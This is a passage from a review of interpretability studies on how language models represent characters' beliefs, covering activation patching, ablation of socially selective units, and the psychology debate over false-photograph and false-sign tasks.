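*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) studied the same Qwen model and two much larger Meta models, with 70 and 405 billion parameters. In its stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla fills a cup with coffee, and the question is what one of them believes a container holds.

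The researchers found that the models label each character, object and drink by its order of appearance. To answer a question, a model uses the labels of the character and object to find the label of the right drink, then retrieves the drink's name. One experiment shows these two steps separately. The right answer to the original story was "coffee", the second drink. The researchers patched in activations from another story whose answer was "tea", the first drink. When they patched layers 34 to 52 of the 70-billion-parameter model, it answered "beer", the first drink in the original story, so the patch had carried over the drink's position rather than its name. When they patched layers after 56, it answered "tea".

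If the story says that Carla can observe Bob, the model takes a further step and uses information about Bob's actions to answer what she believes. Preliminary tests suggested that the 70-billion-parameter model goes through similar steps on BigToM, whose stories are more natural. However, it encoded the information differently, so a signal taken from one set of stories might not work in the other.

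In models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, Steele and colleagues also found that one part of the activations stores a value, such as "blue", and another, at the end of the question, determines whether the model reports the belief or the reality. When they copied the second part from a sentence about someone's belief about a different object in a different colour, the model switched from the cup's real colour to the colour Anna believed it was in every case. It never gave the colour from the other sentence.

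The three accounts fit together reasonably well. Each describes a signal that determines which information to use and a later step that retrieves it. Sahin and colleagues suggest that their divergence signal chooses between the old and current versions, and that the process Prakash and colleagues found then fetches the word. But nobody has shown that the signals are the same. Steele and colleagues found separate mechanisms for selecting belief and reality, whereas Sahin and colleagues could push a single signal in either direction. Both findings could be right, because the stories differ in how they convey belief. Anna's is stated outright, while Alice's depends on what she saw.

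In their companion paper, Steele and colleagues found that models with about 3 billion parameters use the same mechanism for beliefs as for dreams, the past and hypothetical situations. A component learned from one kind of context controlled the others with scores of 0.71 to 0.89, where 0 is the effect of a random change and 1 is full control.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) identified the units in 20 models that responded most differently to social questions, such as those about false beliefs, and matched controls, such as those about false photographs. When they switched those units off, scores fell on theory of mind and on interpreting hints and irony. The drop in theory of mind was 0.25 on the scale of their statistical model, but only 0.06 larger than when they switched off the same number of unresponsive units. Switching off the selected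 units also impaired the models' ability to keep track of objects. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) similarly reports that disrupting a very small set of parameters that mattered for theory of mind also damaged general language understanding. Models may have some specialised machinery for reasoning about minds, but these methods have not isolated it from more general abilities.

### The old dispute over false photographs

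For decades, psychologists have given children the photograph task and argued about what it shows. Typically developing children find it about as hard as a false-belief task. But autistic children often pass the photograph task and fail the belief task, as do deaf children whose hearing parents don't sign, according to *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*. Many researchers took the result for autistic children as evidence of a separate ability for understanding minds.

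In *The curious incident of the photo that was accused of being false*, Perner and Leekam (2008) objected that the two tasks aren't equivalent. A photograph of the truck on Elm Avenue is still a true record of where the truck was, whereas Alice's belief about where the truck is now is wrong. They consider a false sign a better comparison, such as a signpost indicating that an ice cream van is at the playground when it has moved to the church.

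Results with signs look quite different. Leekam (2016), in *Social cognitive impairment and autism*, reports that children's scores on sign and belief tasks are strongly correlated, that training on one can improve the other, and that autistic children have difficulty with both. But training did not transfer between photographs and beliefs. Leekam concludes that the difficulty is with representations in general. Apperly, Samson and colleagues, in *Testing the domain-specificity of a theory of mind deficit in brain-injured patients*, found a compatible result: 11 patients performed very similarly on false belief tasks and an improved photograph task.

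The same objection applies to the language-model results. Sahin and colleagues' photographs and copied lists are out of date rather than false. In one of their Python tests, the heads distinguished a copied list from a shared one even after the researchers controlled for whether the item in question had changed. The correlation was modest, but it suggests the signal means something like "use the stored version" rather than "this is wrong". Stories about misleading signs would test whether the heads also respond to something that misrepresents the present.

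### What a general mechanism can and cannot do

Qwen uses shared machinery for these stories and for Python lists, which have no characters or plot, so it is less likely to be passing the stories by remembering the Sally-Anne plot. The shared machinery also gives some reason to expect success with new content, because a model that can keep an old version of something separate from the current one could do so for vials, passports or hair colour. Sahin and colleagues acknowledge that a template could still explain their results, although it would have to be very abstract.

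But before the heads can signal that Alice's belief is out of date, the model has to infer that driving away kept her from learning about the move. That requires knowledge about people, which doesn't help in understanding what `copy()` does. The shared mechanism for keeping contexts apart isn't enough on its own. Qwen2.5-3B has it, yet was unreliable at inferring a belief from what someone saw. In stories where a character sees only one of two people paint a cup, its accuracy varied by 28 percentage points depending on whether the painter she saw went first or last.

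The mechanism also leaves out much of what people do with beliefs. It could help a model recognise that Mary doesn't know about the mould in her crisps, but judging whether she was reasonable to buy them also requires a standard of reasonable behaviour. It wouldn't explain why someone is embarrassed, or predict what they will do if they want two incompatible things. Sahin and colleagues did not test desires, intentions or beliefs about beliefs.

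Models may use different internal mechanisms to report a fact than to act on it. In the companion paper by Steele and colleagues, Qwen2.5-3B was given a prompt stating that an object was a certain colour and that objects of that colour went to a certain person. Changing the activations that controlled the reported colour changed the report every time, but never changed who got the object. The separation was less clear in another model, and the task did not involve beliefs. Still, a similar separation could help explain why models correctly report that Mary is unaware but fail to apply that fact.

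Whether such a mechanism counts as theory of mind depends on the definition. The mechanism is irrelevant if the model only has to match people's behaviour, but if it must also match their computation, the answer depends on how people track beliefs. Sahin and colleagues cite brain scans in which one region responds substantially more to false beliefs than to false photographs, which suggests that people have a more specialised mechanism. Perner and Leekam argue that scans including false signs support a general ability instead, in which case the model's mechanism could resemble part of the human one. By Muchovej and colleagues' standard, a general mechanism could be part of a causal theory of mind, but only if the model also combined beliefs with desires to predict actions. Functional theory of mind requires only that the model adapt successfully to other people, by any mechanism.

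All of this evidence comes from open models, most with 3 to 27 billion parameters. Prakash and colleagues tested models with up to 405 billion, but when they added a third character, none of their three models could consistently handle statements about who could see whom. The stories were short and the models answered immediately, often in one word. A reasoning model that first writes out what each character saw may rely on that text instead of working out the answer in a single pass.

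Sahin and colleagues have not yet tried their method on more varied stories, such as ExploreToM's. Altered stories that models get wrong would be especially informative. For example, a model might name the basket even though Sally can see the marble through a glass box. If the divergence signal appears, the model has represented her knowledge incorrectly. If it doesn't, the error probably lies in how the model retrieves the answer.
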